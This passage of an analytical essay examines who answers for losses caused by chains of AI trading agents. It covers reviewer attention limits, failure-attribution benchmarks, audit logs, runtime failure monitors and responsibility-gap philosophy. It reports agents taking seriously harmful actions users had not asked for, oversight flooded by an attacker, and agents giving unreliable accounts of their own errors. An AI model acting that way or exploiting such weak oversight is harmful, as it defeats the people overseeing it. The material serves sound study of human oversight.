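These figures do not measure how well anyone reviewed what they approved. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who read nothing and refused 3% at random, and that person would catch only 3% of the bad ones. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and also did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

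Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents built by its customers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. It is also an average over all the actions, so it is little evidence of how carefully people checked the 8,000 or so that appeared irreversible.

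The closest thing to evidence on outcomes comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each.

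### A thousand proposals a day

Some simple arithmetic shows what a busy approver is up against. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 proposals a day and one person spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes without a break. If two of the proposals are bad and the reviewer catches 60% of bad ones, then on average

2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

bad proposals pass each day, or 200 in a year of 250 working days. The 60% is an assumption, and a generous one given the experiments. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, about 1.7 would pass each day.

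The reviewer will also refuse some good proposals. If they refuse 1% of the 998 good ones, they will make about ten unnecessary refusals a day and about one correct one. Their colleagues will mostly see the reviewer as a source of delay, and the reviewer may learn to stop refusing.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and each request as using some of it. An attacker could therefore exhaust it by flooding the reviewer with requests. His results come from modelling rather than observation, and he presents them as a reason to run a study with people.

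If attention is limited, the firm should have the reviewer check fewer proposals. Suppose software picks out the 50 most doubtful, giving the same reviewer ten minutes for each. If those 50 include 90% of the bad proposals and the reviewer catches 90% of those, 81% of the bad proposals are caught. The average number of bad proposals that get through falls to 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 a day, less than half as many for the same working hours. But the other 950 proposals go ahead unread, so the firm depends on its limits to contain any bad ones the software missed.

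### Conditions under which approval works

Approval is most likely to work when the approver knows independently what the action should be. The Citigroup trader discovered the mistake because the risk screen didn't match the figure they had in mind. They had missed it earlier because a faulty field displayed the figure they expected. Catching a mistake this way therefore also depends on the software, which should hold the order when data is missing instead of filling in a number.

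To catch a bad action, the approver has to see the action itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level detail. The people who reject 39% of an agent's plans may read them carefully and still be unable to find such an error.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. In the share sale, that could mean checking the research agent's figure before the sizing agent uses it. If an agent asks for approval only after committing an irreversible action, the person can no longer approve or refuse it.

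The approver also needs enough skill to judge the work, and few enough requests to keep paying attention. Anthropic's results suggest that reviewers pay much less attention to the fiftieth request in a session than to the first. A firm could switch reviewers before then, though the study does not show whether a break would restore a reviewer's attention.

Finally, the firm has to measure how many bad proposals its approvers catch, which it can't learn from an approval log. It can plant a few wrong orders in the queue and count how many the approvers refuse. If they catch one in seven, the approval step offers little protection, and the firm can't reasonably blame the next approver who misses a bad order.

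### An experiment on agent-to-agent proposals

In the experiments above, people checked the work of a single agent. An error that began with another agent may be harder to notice, because each handover can make it look more like established fact. Anthropic runs its automated check whenever its coding agent delegates work to a second agent, partly because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if the user had given it. An approver at the end of a chain could easily mistake an agent's instruction for the user's in the same way.

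A useful experiment would put professional dealing staff in front of a realistic queue of orders drafted by a chain of agents. Two orders in every 1,000 would contain an error that an upstream agent had introduced, such as a misread unit. The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of these conditions:

| What the reviewer receives | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| 1,000 finished orders a day | Ordinary approval of a chain's output |
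| The same orders, with the source document and the intended quantity | Whether independent information helps |
| The same information, but only for 50 orders a day that software has selected | Whether a lighter load helps |
| The same information for all 1,000 orders, and a duty to explain every miss to a manager | Whether accountability helps |

The researchers would run an automated check on the same orders, and have another group prepare orders without agents to see how many errors people make on their own. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, the time it takes, mental effort and how well people recover from the error. For share sales, the researchers should also count good orders that reviewers refused and bad ones they noticed only after release.

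The experiment would have to be large because bad orders are rare. If reviewers catch about 60% of them, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 planted errors in each condition. At two a day, each condition would require about 185 days of reviewing, or 740 for all four. Ten reviewers could finish in 74 working days, though the researchers would need more people to be confident that the results did not depend on those ten. Planting errors more often would shorten the experiment but would probably keep the reviewers unusually alert.

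A firm could run the experiment on a live trading desk without risking any money. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command appeared only as text on the screen, so approving it by mistake did not run it. A trading firm could likewise have its approval gate discard every planted order, even if a reviewer approved it. Reviewers would know that the queue contained some planted orders, but not which ones.

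If reviewers with the document and the intended quantity caught nearly all the errors at 1,000 orders a day, it would be fair to expect approvers to answer for what they let through. If they caught that many only at 50 orders a day, approvers could answer for their decisions only where the firm kept the queue that short. If the automated check did better than every group and the reviewers caught almost nothing it had missed, the firm would have little reason to ask for human approval.

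## Whether the faulty link can be found afterwards

If approvers often miss bad orders, some of those orders will reach the market, and somebody will have to work out where each one went wrong. To divide a loss according to who had control, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened, find the steps without which the loss would not have occurred, and judge whose conduct fell short.

An investigator can find out what went wrong without being able to establish what someone should have done to prevent it. The SEC traced Knight Capital's loss to the one server that a technician had missed, but it still had to decide what the firm should have done. In the share sale, someone with the document and the agents' messages could quickly show that 40,000 shares had become 40,000 lots. That would not settle whether the supplier should have caught the error in testing.

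Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. None of the three agents in the share sale reported a problem. Because agents can fail silently, researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault by reading the log.

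### The Who&When dataset

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a dataset published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from two systems, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, in which several language-model agents work together. People read each log and marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the system to fail.

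The tests compared three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for the error. The model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first decisive error, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. It named the right agent about half the time, but the right step much less often. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results for one model as 51% to 54% accuracy for the agent and about 13% for the step.

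Newer models do somewhat better. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method identified the right agent in 46.7% of cases and the right step in 27.2%. It came within three steps of the right one in 60.9% of cases, but a random guess would do so 58% of the time in a ten-step log, and Captain-Agent's logs average fewer than ten model calls.

A method can identify the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times. Knowing the agent might be enough to decide which supplier to question, but the investigator needs to know the step to show what the supplier's product did wrong.

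### Results with fuller records

Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced, but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone. They collected 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and a coding system called SWE-Agent, and recorded each agent's inputs, instructions and tool calls as well. They then had a language model search these records for the fault:

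| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record, but not the task's correct answer | 59% | 26% |
| The full record, and the ability to rerun parts of the task | 67% | 33% |

After a trading loss, the investigator usually knows the correct answer, because the portfolio manager can say how many shares the fund meant to sell. But if the firm bought its research agent from a supplier, it may have only the agent's outputs, as in the first row of the table.

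Other researchers claim further progress on the original dataset, Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of the dataset, ahead of the method from Wang, Wu and colleagues' *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained for this task beat much larger general models by up to 18.18%. But every method in the error-propagation comparison was much worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the responsible agent.

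### Long logs and unfamiliar systems

Early mistakes in long runs are especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues found the faulty step in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. The mistake in the share sale, a misread unit, came at the very beginning.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, reports that many guesses on the longer Who&When logs were more than 30 steps away from the true faulty step. The error-propagation method held up relatively well as logs grew longer, so length may become less of a problem. People seem to find long logs harder too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators read each of 486 failed runs. At least two agreed on a usable label in 98.2% of the customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 91.9% of the coding runs, which averaged 120.

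There is less evidence on unfamiliar systems. Chen and colleagues' best method found the faulty step about 30% of the time on each of their three systems. But the step-by-step method found it 22% of the time on Captain-Agent and only 7% on SWE-Agent, so a firm can't assume that a published figure will apply to its own agents.

Many of the larger datasets also contain errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers who built *Who&When Pro* replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, injected an error, and kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But planted errors can leave signs that give them away, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such signs in *Who&When Pro*. On another dataset, a simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, a general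 language model, but only because the program did better on planted errors. The program did worse on failures that agents had produced on their own, the kind a trading firm would have to investigate.

### How a labelling rule assigns blame

The correct answers in these datasets depend partly on a view about who should have done what. Under the Who&When approach, the decisive step in the share sale would probably be the research agent's misreading. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later checker if that checker was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and missed it, because until then the system could have recovered. If the portfolio manager counts as part of the system, they would place the failure in the share sale at the approval.

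Both rules can be useful to an engineer. But a firm that used one of them to divide the $840,000 loss would already have chosen whether to hold the supplier or the approver responsible, and the software would only be applying that choice.

Even with an agreed rule, people sometimes disagree. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an initial agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so some of the labels that the software has to match were disputed at first.

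The tests also leave out causes that aren't steps taken by an agent. The firm had no limit on the size of an order, and that omission would not appear in any agent's log. A method that must name an agent and a step can't identify it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed 12 of 100 failed runs from one of its test sets because no agent's behaviour had caused the failure. That was sensible for a test set, but in a dispute over money those could be the cases where the deployer owes the whole loss.

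### Replaying the run with one step changed

An investigator can also test a suspected cause by restoring the agents to the moment before the research agent replied, changing "40,000 lots" to "40,000 shares", and letting the later agents continue in a simulated market. If the order comes out at 40,000 shares, the misreading probably caused the error. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this kind of replay raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed accuracy in identifying the faulty agent.

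A language model may answer differently each time, so a single rerun can mislead an investigator. Suppose the research agent misreads this document in 60% of runs. An investigator who changes something irrelevant and reruns the whole task once still has a 40% chance of getting a correct order, and may conclude that the change fixed it. They have to run both versions several times. If the original fails in 12 of 20 runs and the corrected one in none, the estimated difference is 60 percentage points, which is a practical version of the causal measure that Hu and colleagues propose. Smaller effects need many more runs. Reliably distinguishing a 60% failure rate from a 40% one takes about 95 runs of each version.

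The investigator can reduce this variation by reusing the other agents' recorded outputs. But once one agent's output changes, the next agent receives a different input than in the original run, so its recorded reply no longer applies. The investigator also needs the original version of every model, and a supplier may have withdrawn one of them.

Joint causes are a deeper problem. In the share sale, replay would only confirm that correcting any one of the four failures would have prevented the loss. The investigator would still have to divide the loss among the four failures, using the Shapley value or some other rule.

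Replay can also clear every agent when more than one is at fault. Suppose the research agent misreads shares as lots, and the sizing agent wrongly multiplies every quantity by 100, whatever the unit. If the investigator corrects only the research agent, the sizing agent still turns 40,000 shares into 4,000,000. If the investigator corrects only the sizing agent, it receives 40,000 lots and correctly converts them to 4,000,000 shares. Neither correction alone prevents the oversized order. The investigator would have to correct both agents at once, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly as runs get longer.

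### How much of the chain a log preserves

All of these methods need a usable log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of whether a log connects each action to the people and agents behind it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves the whole chain, from whoever started it to whoever carried out the action. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties that an investigator can recover, working back from whoever carried out the action, before reaching a gap.

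Suppose the portfolio manager gives the sale to the sizing agent, which asks the research agent for a figure and later asks the executing agent to send the order. The log records everything except that last request:

| Action | Full chain | What the log preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | Research agent, sizing agent, portfolio manager | 3 of 3 |
| Drafting the order | Sizing agent, portfolio manager | 2 of 2 |
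| Sending the order | Executing agent, sizing agent, portfolio manager | 1 of 3, because the sizing agent's request is missing |

The log preserves the whole chain for two of the three actions, so

attribution completeness = 2/3, or about 67%,

attribution chain depth = (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2.

If the missing request were included, completeness would be 100% and the depth would be 8/3, or about 2.7. The portfolio manager's name may appear elsewhere in the log, but it doesn't count towards the third chain because nothing connects it to the executing agent.

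The completeness score can be high even when the important link is missing. If the log also contained 100 price lookups with complete chains, the score would rise to 102 out of 103, or 99%, though the $200 million order would still be unexplained. Nian and colleagues let each firm decide which actions are relevant, so the firm could calculate a separate score for irreversible actions, which would be zero here.

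They don't establish what score is good enough. Even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the misread unit, because the score measures whether the chain is visible, not whether anyone in it made a mistake.

### Warnings while a run is in progress

Hu and colleagues tested a related use of logs. They trained monitors on past runs to estimate from an unfinished log whether the agent was about to fail. The tests covered four sets of tasks, including web browsing and customer service. A partial log counted as positive if the run failed within a fixed number of further steps. All the trained monitors distinguished these logs from the others better than chance, and they substantially outperformed a language model not trained for the task.

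One version sorted behaviour into states that a person can read. In web browsing, a search that didn't match the task had a risk score of 0.51 and typically appeared about a quarter of the way through the run. A trading firm could use a warning like this to pause an order before release.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the mismatched search points to the developer of the agent's search skill, and that a detour to an outside search engine points to the platform operator. Their experiments did not test these interpretations against failures whose cause was known. A warning sign may also be a symptom of an earlier error elsewhere, which is probably the case when an agent clicks the same button six times.

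### What a trading firm should keep

Recording inputs is at least as important as recording outputs. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs from their full records, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether an agent misread good information or received bad information. The firm in the share sale would need to keep at least these records:

| Record | What it could settle |
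|---|---|
| Prompts and all other input to each agent | Whether the word "shares" reached the research agent |
| Each agent's complete output | Where "shares" became "lots", and whether a remark about the unit got lost |
| Versions of the models, software and instructions | Whether an update had changed how the agent read documents |
| Tool calls, with the values sent and returned | Which document the agent opened, and what order it sent |
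| Approvals, with the screen as displayed | What the portfolio manager could have noticed |
| Limits in force at the time, and who set them | Whether the order broke a limit, or no limit existed |

Nian and colleagues show that an investigator cannot decide whether anyone broke a rule if the rule depends on a fact that nobody recorded, however many other events the log contains. For example, a firm that stores every order but overwrites its old limits can't later prove which limit applied to a given order.

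The records also need protection against later changes. The system can link each entry to the previous one with a fingerprint, so that altering one entry breaks the links after it. It can also add a digital signature that an outsider can check. It has to do both as events happen, because a firm that signs its log after the loss can only prove that nobody has changed the log since it was signed.

An agent's own explanation of its error is weak evidence. If the investigator asks the research agent why it wrote "lots", the model will generate a plausible answer from the available text, but it has no reliable record of how it produced the earlier reply. It may cite a confusing table heading that had no effect. Notes the agent wrote during the run are better because they predate the loss, but they can also omit what influenced the result. The investigator can treat either as a lead and test it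 by replay.

Even without a log, an auditor may be able to work out which agent wrote which passage by using a method from Nian and colleagues that hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's wording. In systems of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. But the firm must install it beforehand, and a figure such as "4,000,000" on an order form is probably too short to carry a pattern.

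### The cost of full logs and the privacy problem

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If the desk handles 1,000 orders a day, each order takes 30 steps, and the record of each step is 80 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 words, the records take up 2.4 gigabytes a day. Over a year of 250 working days, that adds up to 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Recording doesn't have to slow the agents much either. In a test that Nian and colleagues cite, a system that checked and signed a record of each tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. They built that system themselves, so an independent test would be useful. The system recorded which agent made each call but not the full chain behind it, the same gap as in the share-sale log.

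Privacy is the stronger objection to complete logs, because full inputs may include clients' names, employees' messages and trading plans that competitors would like to see. A complete log puts all this in one place, and data protection law may require the firm to keep less of it. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting records and removing personal details, but they admit they haven't shown which of these methods would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

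The firm could keep complete records for irreversible actions and much less for the rest. It could encrypt the records, require two people to open them, and allow access only after an incident or for a planned audit. It should be careful about replacing a document with its fingerprint, because the fingerprint can prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can read the unit from it. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute that begins a year after the trade.

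When several companies supply the agents, each may hold only part of the record. The asset manager should therefore agree on access to the supplier's logs before it buys the research agent, because a supplier facing a claim will have little reason to volunteer them.

### How accurate a method must be

A method can help engineers even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an engineer has to find one faulty step in a log of 30 and will recognise it when they see it. Checking steps in random order takes 15.5 checks on average. If software names the right step 30% of the time and the engineer checks that one first, the average falls to

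0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 16 = 11.5 checks.

This saves about a quarter of the work, and a wrong suggestion costs only one extra check.

A wrong answer costs far more when it determines who pays. Dividing the share-sale loss by control and foreseeability assigned $252,000 of it to the research agent's supplier. Software that was right 67% of the time would charge the wrong party for about 33 out of 100 losses of that size, a total of $8.3 million.

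Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The 67% figure may not meet that standard in a particular case, because it is an average over three research systems and the chance of being right in that case could be much lower. In Captain-Agent, Chen and colleagues' method identified the responsible agent in 53% of cases when that agent processed data, but in only 22% when it worked with the web. If the same pattern held in trading, some suppliers would regularly escape responsibility while others paid in their place.

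For dividing losses without a full investigation, a reasonable minimum might be 95% accuracy in naming the responsible party, measured on natural failures of the same system. That threshold is a judgement, but none of these results comes close to it. Such accuracy would also be hard to demonstrate. Even with no errors, a firm would need to test the method on 59 past failures to be 95% confident that its true accuracy was above 95%, and few firms will have that many comparable losses.

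Software that looks for the faulty step would be more useful if it showed how uncertain its results were. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) applies a statistical technique that returns a set of suspect steps rather than one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the faulty step, and the guarantee holds on average if new failures resemble the ones used for calibration. If a 95% set contained only steps by the research agent, the firm would have a good reason to begin its claim with that supplier. If it included steps by all three agents, an investigator would have to decide between the companies. In either case, someone would still have to judge whether the supplier had been careless.

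## Whether naming a person is fair and changes conduct

Investigators may never establish which company's agent caused a loss, but a firm can decide in advance which of its people will answer for it. The approval log lists the portfolio manager, the statement of responsibilities lists the head of trading, and a delegation record starts with whoever first granted the authority. An opinion article in Undark (2026) proposes a "human-of-record" for agents, a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and remains answerable for what it does.

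Adding a name to a form takes almost no effort, so a firm may do it without changing anything else. The named person may then have no real chance of preventing a loss, and the agents will be no safer.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that for some machines it would be unfair to name anyone as responsible. He starts from ordinary practice. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for what it does; otherwise the maker is. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual defines where the operator's responsibility ends, because it gives them control by telling them what to expect from the machine.

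His argument against extending this practice to learning machines has four premises:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. People often can't supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or does a job for which no expert is available.
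4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that there will be harms for which nobody is fairly responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so it will inevitably make some mistakes.

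In the share sale, the second premise is the questionable one. The language model behind the research agent normally does not change between updates, so it does not learn on the job as the lift does. It is still unpredictable in that nobody could have known it would misread this document, but anyone could have predicted that it would eventually misread some document.

Matthias dismisses a reply of this kind in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. This seems too quick. Suppose the head of trading knows that the research agent misreads one document in 1,000 and still lets it set order sizes with no upper limit. They can fairly answer for running that risk, which was fully under their control even though the particular misreading wasn't. Matthias allows something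 similar when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers.

That leaves a smaller gap, the cases where people took sensible precautions and the harm happened anyway. The share sale would be one of them only if the firm had tested the agent, set a reasonable limit and provided an informative approval screen, and the fault was one nobody had seen before. As Matthias notes, society already handles such accidents by blaming nobody and sharing the cost through insurance or taxes.

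In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, which is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. Six parties could have to answer for some of the share sale, which might make it look like a case of abundance, but none of them necessarily deserves blame.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that a person can agree to be responsible before anything happens. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) develops this idea for military robots in response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagined a robot that decides by itself to kill surrendering soldiers. He argued that punishing the robot would be pointless because it can't suffer, and that punishing a person who neither ordered the attack nor took part in it would be unfair. He concluded that armies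 should not use such robots.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person of high enough standing could publicly accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, even with no other connection to a particular act. They call this "blank check" responsibility, in which the person gives up some freedom in exchange for the prestige of an office. They don't endorse the robots themselves. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, by assigning responsibility to someone who did not cause the harm, but they think their version is fair because the person gives informed consent.

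The head of trading at an asset manager could agree by contract to accept responsibility for everything the agents do, and would presumably ask for a higher salary. This works well for some duties, such as promising to explain a loss, contribute to its cost, or resign.

Signing a contract can't make the head of trading deserve blame, because blaming someone means judging that they did something wrong. The head of trading deserves blame if they were careless, whether or not they signed, but not if they took every reasonable precaution.

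The head of trading's consent also has to be voluntary and informed. It is barely voluntary if the firm adds the clause after the agents are already running and the alternative is losing the job. They also need to know how large a loss they could be answering for. With the $10 million cap on daily sales, it would be roughly $300,000 on a very bad day. Without a cap, they would be answering for an unknown amount, and a sensible person would refuse to sign.

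### Four gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate it into four kinds, each with its own gap, and argue that Matthias described only the first gap. The table applies each gap to the share sale.

| Gap | What is missing | In the share sale | What naming the head of trading could do |
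|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, on the basis of intention, knowledge or control | Everyone was careful and the agent still misread the unit | Nothing, because a name does not create fault |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The portfolio manager can't explain why the order was for 4,000,000 shares | Give somebody the job of finding out, if the firm kept the records |
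| Public accountability | Public bodies' explanations of their decisions to citizens | This would arise if a city's pension fund ran the agents | Give citizens someone to question, if the suppliers let that person disclose enough |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Each team assumes that another one checks the units | Make it somebody's job to see that the check happens |

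The four gaps also have several causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car whose behaviour is affected by the driver, the car maker, a software company and a machine-learning supplier. Other drivers, whose trips supply its data, also affect it, as do the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. Any of these people might do something wrong but have a good excuse, because they could not have foreseen how their part would combine with the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and large bureaucracies had it long before AI. The share sale can therefore have a responsibility gap even though none of its agents learns while in use.

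Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of single remedies for the same reason. Software that explains an agent's output might help the portfolio manager account for the order, but it wouldn't make anyone check the units. Strict liability would compensate the fund, but the engineers might still not see preventing harm as part of their work. They favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people can do. That is a sensible aim, though a dealing desk would still have to work out what it means for an approval screen.

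Naming a person does not narrow the gap that worried Matthias, but it could narrow two of the others considerably. If a firm names the head of trading because it wants an explanation and a working check, that person can provide both even if they did nothing wrong.

### Answering for a loss without taking the blame

Suppose the head of trading took every reasonable step and the fund still lost $840,000. They could meet the fund's investors, explain how shares were mistaken for lots, apologise, and tell them what the firm has changed. This would not be an admission of fault, but it would treat the investors as people who are owed an explanation, which a payment and a form letter would not do.

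A firm can fairly make these duties a condition of the job. They take time and may be unpleasant, but they don't imply that the person was careless. But the person should have had some part in choosing or running the agents. A press officer who had never heard of the research agent could read out a statement but couldn't answer questions about the agent.

In practice, people may not separate explaining an accident from being to blame for it. The person who publicly explains it is often the easiest to blame, particularly when the other possible causes are a supplier's software and a decision somebody made two years earlier.

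### The moral crumple zone

A person named as responsible can become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone, someone with limited control over an automated system who absorbs the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

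Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water began to drain away. The control room operators faced many alarms, concluded there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

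The control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water around the reactor core, so the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later recommended better control rooms, but also wrote that without the human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

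Elish agrees that the operators' actions helped to cause the accident and made it worse. But she objects that attention focused on them rather than on the people who had designed the control room, put off the repairs and neglected to enforce standards. She sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The pilots' controls operated the plane through a computer.

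The full tank at Three Mile Island resembles the faulty field on the Citigroup trader's screen. But regulators penalised Citigroup and not the trader, just as the SEC penalised Knight Capital and not the technician. Investigators can evidently avoid making the nearest person take the blame for a system's failure, at least when they have time to study the whole system.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

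The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a harder case because the person closest to it, the safety driver, had plainly done something wrong. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver's mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console at the start and was looking down towards it. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact, when the car was about 17 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 39 mph. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres away from him.

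Uber had made mistakes of its own:

- Its software was not programmed to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to documents that Fortune (2019) reported.
- The car was a Volvo with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both were off while Uber's system was driving, as METRO Magazine reported.
- Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the previous 18 months. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes most as minor rear-end collisions, but on one occasion a safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on crash.

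The safety board voted unanimously that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

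The driver was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had a steering wheel, brakes and one main task, and nothing about the car forced her to look at a phone. It is fair to blame her for looking at it, even though people find it hard to keep watching a machine that usually works. Blaming her for the whole accident would be unfair, because she had no say in what the software could recognise or whether the Volvo's own braking stayed on. She was also there because the system was unfinished, and Uber relied on her attention to make up for what it had not yet built.

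The board's wording leaves room for that distinction, but "probable cause" and "contributing factor" are easy to misread as a ranking of blame. The driver's mistake came last, but that doesn't make it more of a cause than a decision Uber's managers made months earlier with plenty of time to think.

If the driver had been watching the road and the car had warned her only one second before impact, she would have had just as little time to react, and blaming her would have been clearly unjust. Whether it is fair to blame the portfolio manager depends on the same kind of detail, but the approval log would show the same name and the same click whether they had studied the screen or ignored it.

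### Why blame has to follow carelessness

Naming someone might still be worthwhile if it prevented losses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to aim for a high level of safety. This is plausible, but the effect depends on whether the people who escape blame are the careful ones.

Suppose that testing the research agent would cut the chance of a large loss in any year from 10% to 2%, and that skipping the tests would add $10,000 to the head of trading's bonus. If the regulator acts against them after a loss, it costs them $300,000 in fines and lost earnings. Let *p* be the chance that it acts. If it acts only against careless managers, skipping the tests costs the head of trading an average of

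10% × *p* × $300,000 = $30,000 × *p* a year.

A careful manager pays nothing. Testing is therefore the better choice for the head of trading whenever *p* is above one in three.

Now suppose the named person pays the penalty after every loss on which the regulator acts, whatever they did beforehand. The careful manager then also expects to pay 2% × *p* × $300,000, or $6,000 × *p*. This reduces the saving from being careful to $24,000 × *p*, so testing is worth it only if *p* is above 42%.

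These calculations leave out conscience and reputation, and they assume that the regulator can always tell who was careless. But they show how much depends on enforcement. If the regulator acted after only one loss in ten, neither rule would give a purely selfish manager enough reason to run the tests.

A manager who expects punishment whatever they do also has a reason not to report near misses, since any report might later be used as evidence against them. Under a rule that protects careful managers, the same report helps show that they were paying attention.

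### What British banks reported about the senior managers' regime

British banks had to name senior managers long before AI agents could trade, so their experience gives some idea of what naming a person does. In 2019 the regulator, the FCA, examined the first three years. Its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms and several other organisations.

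Senior managers at all the firms could explain what they were accountable for. Firms described stronger leadership on conduct and more detailed conversations about it, and they had tightened their controls on approving new products and businesses. That last change is probably the most relevant to AI, because a head of trading who must approve a new agent is in a similar position. The FCA thought the tighter controls might have made firms more cautious about innovation, but did not see this as bad if firms got the balance right.

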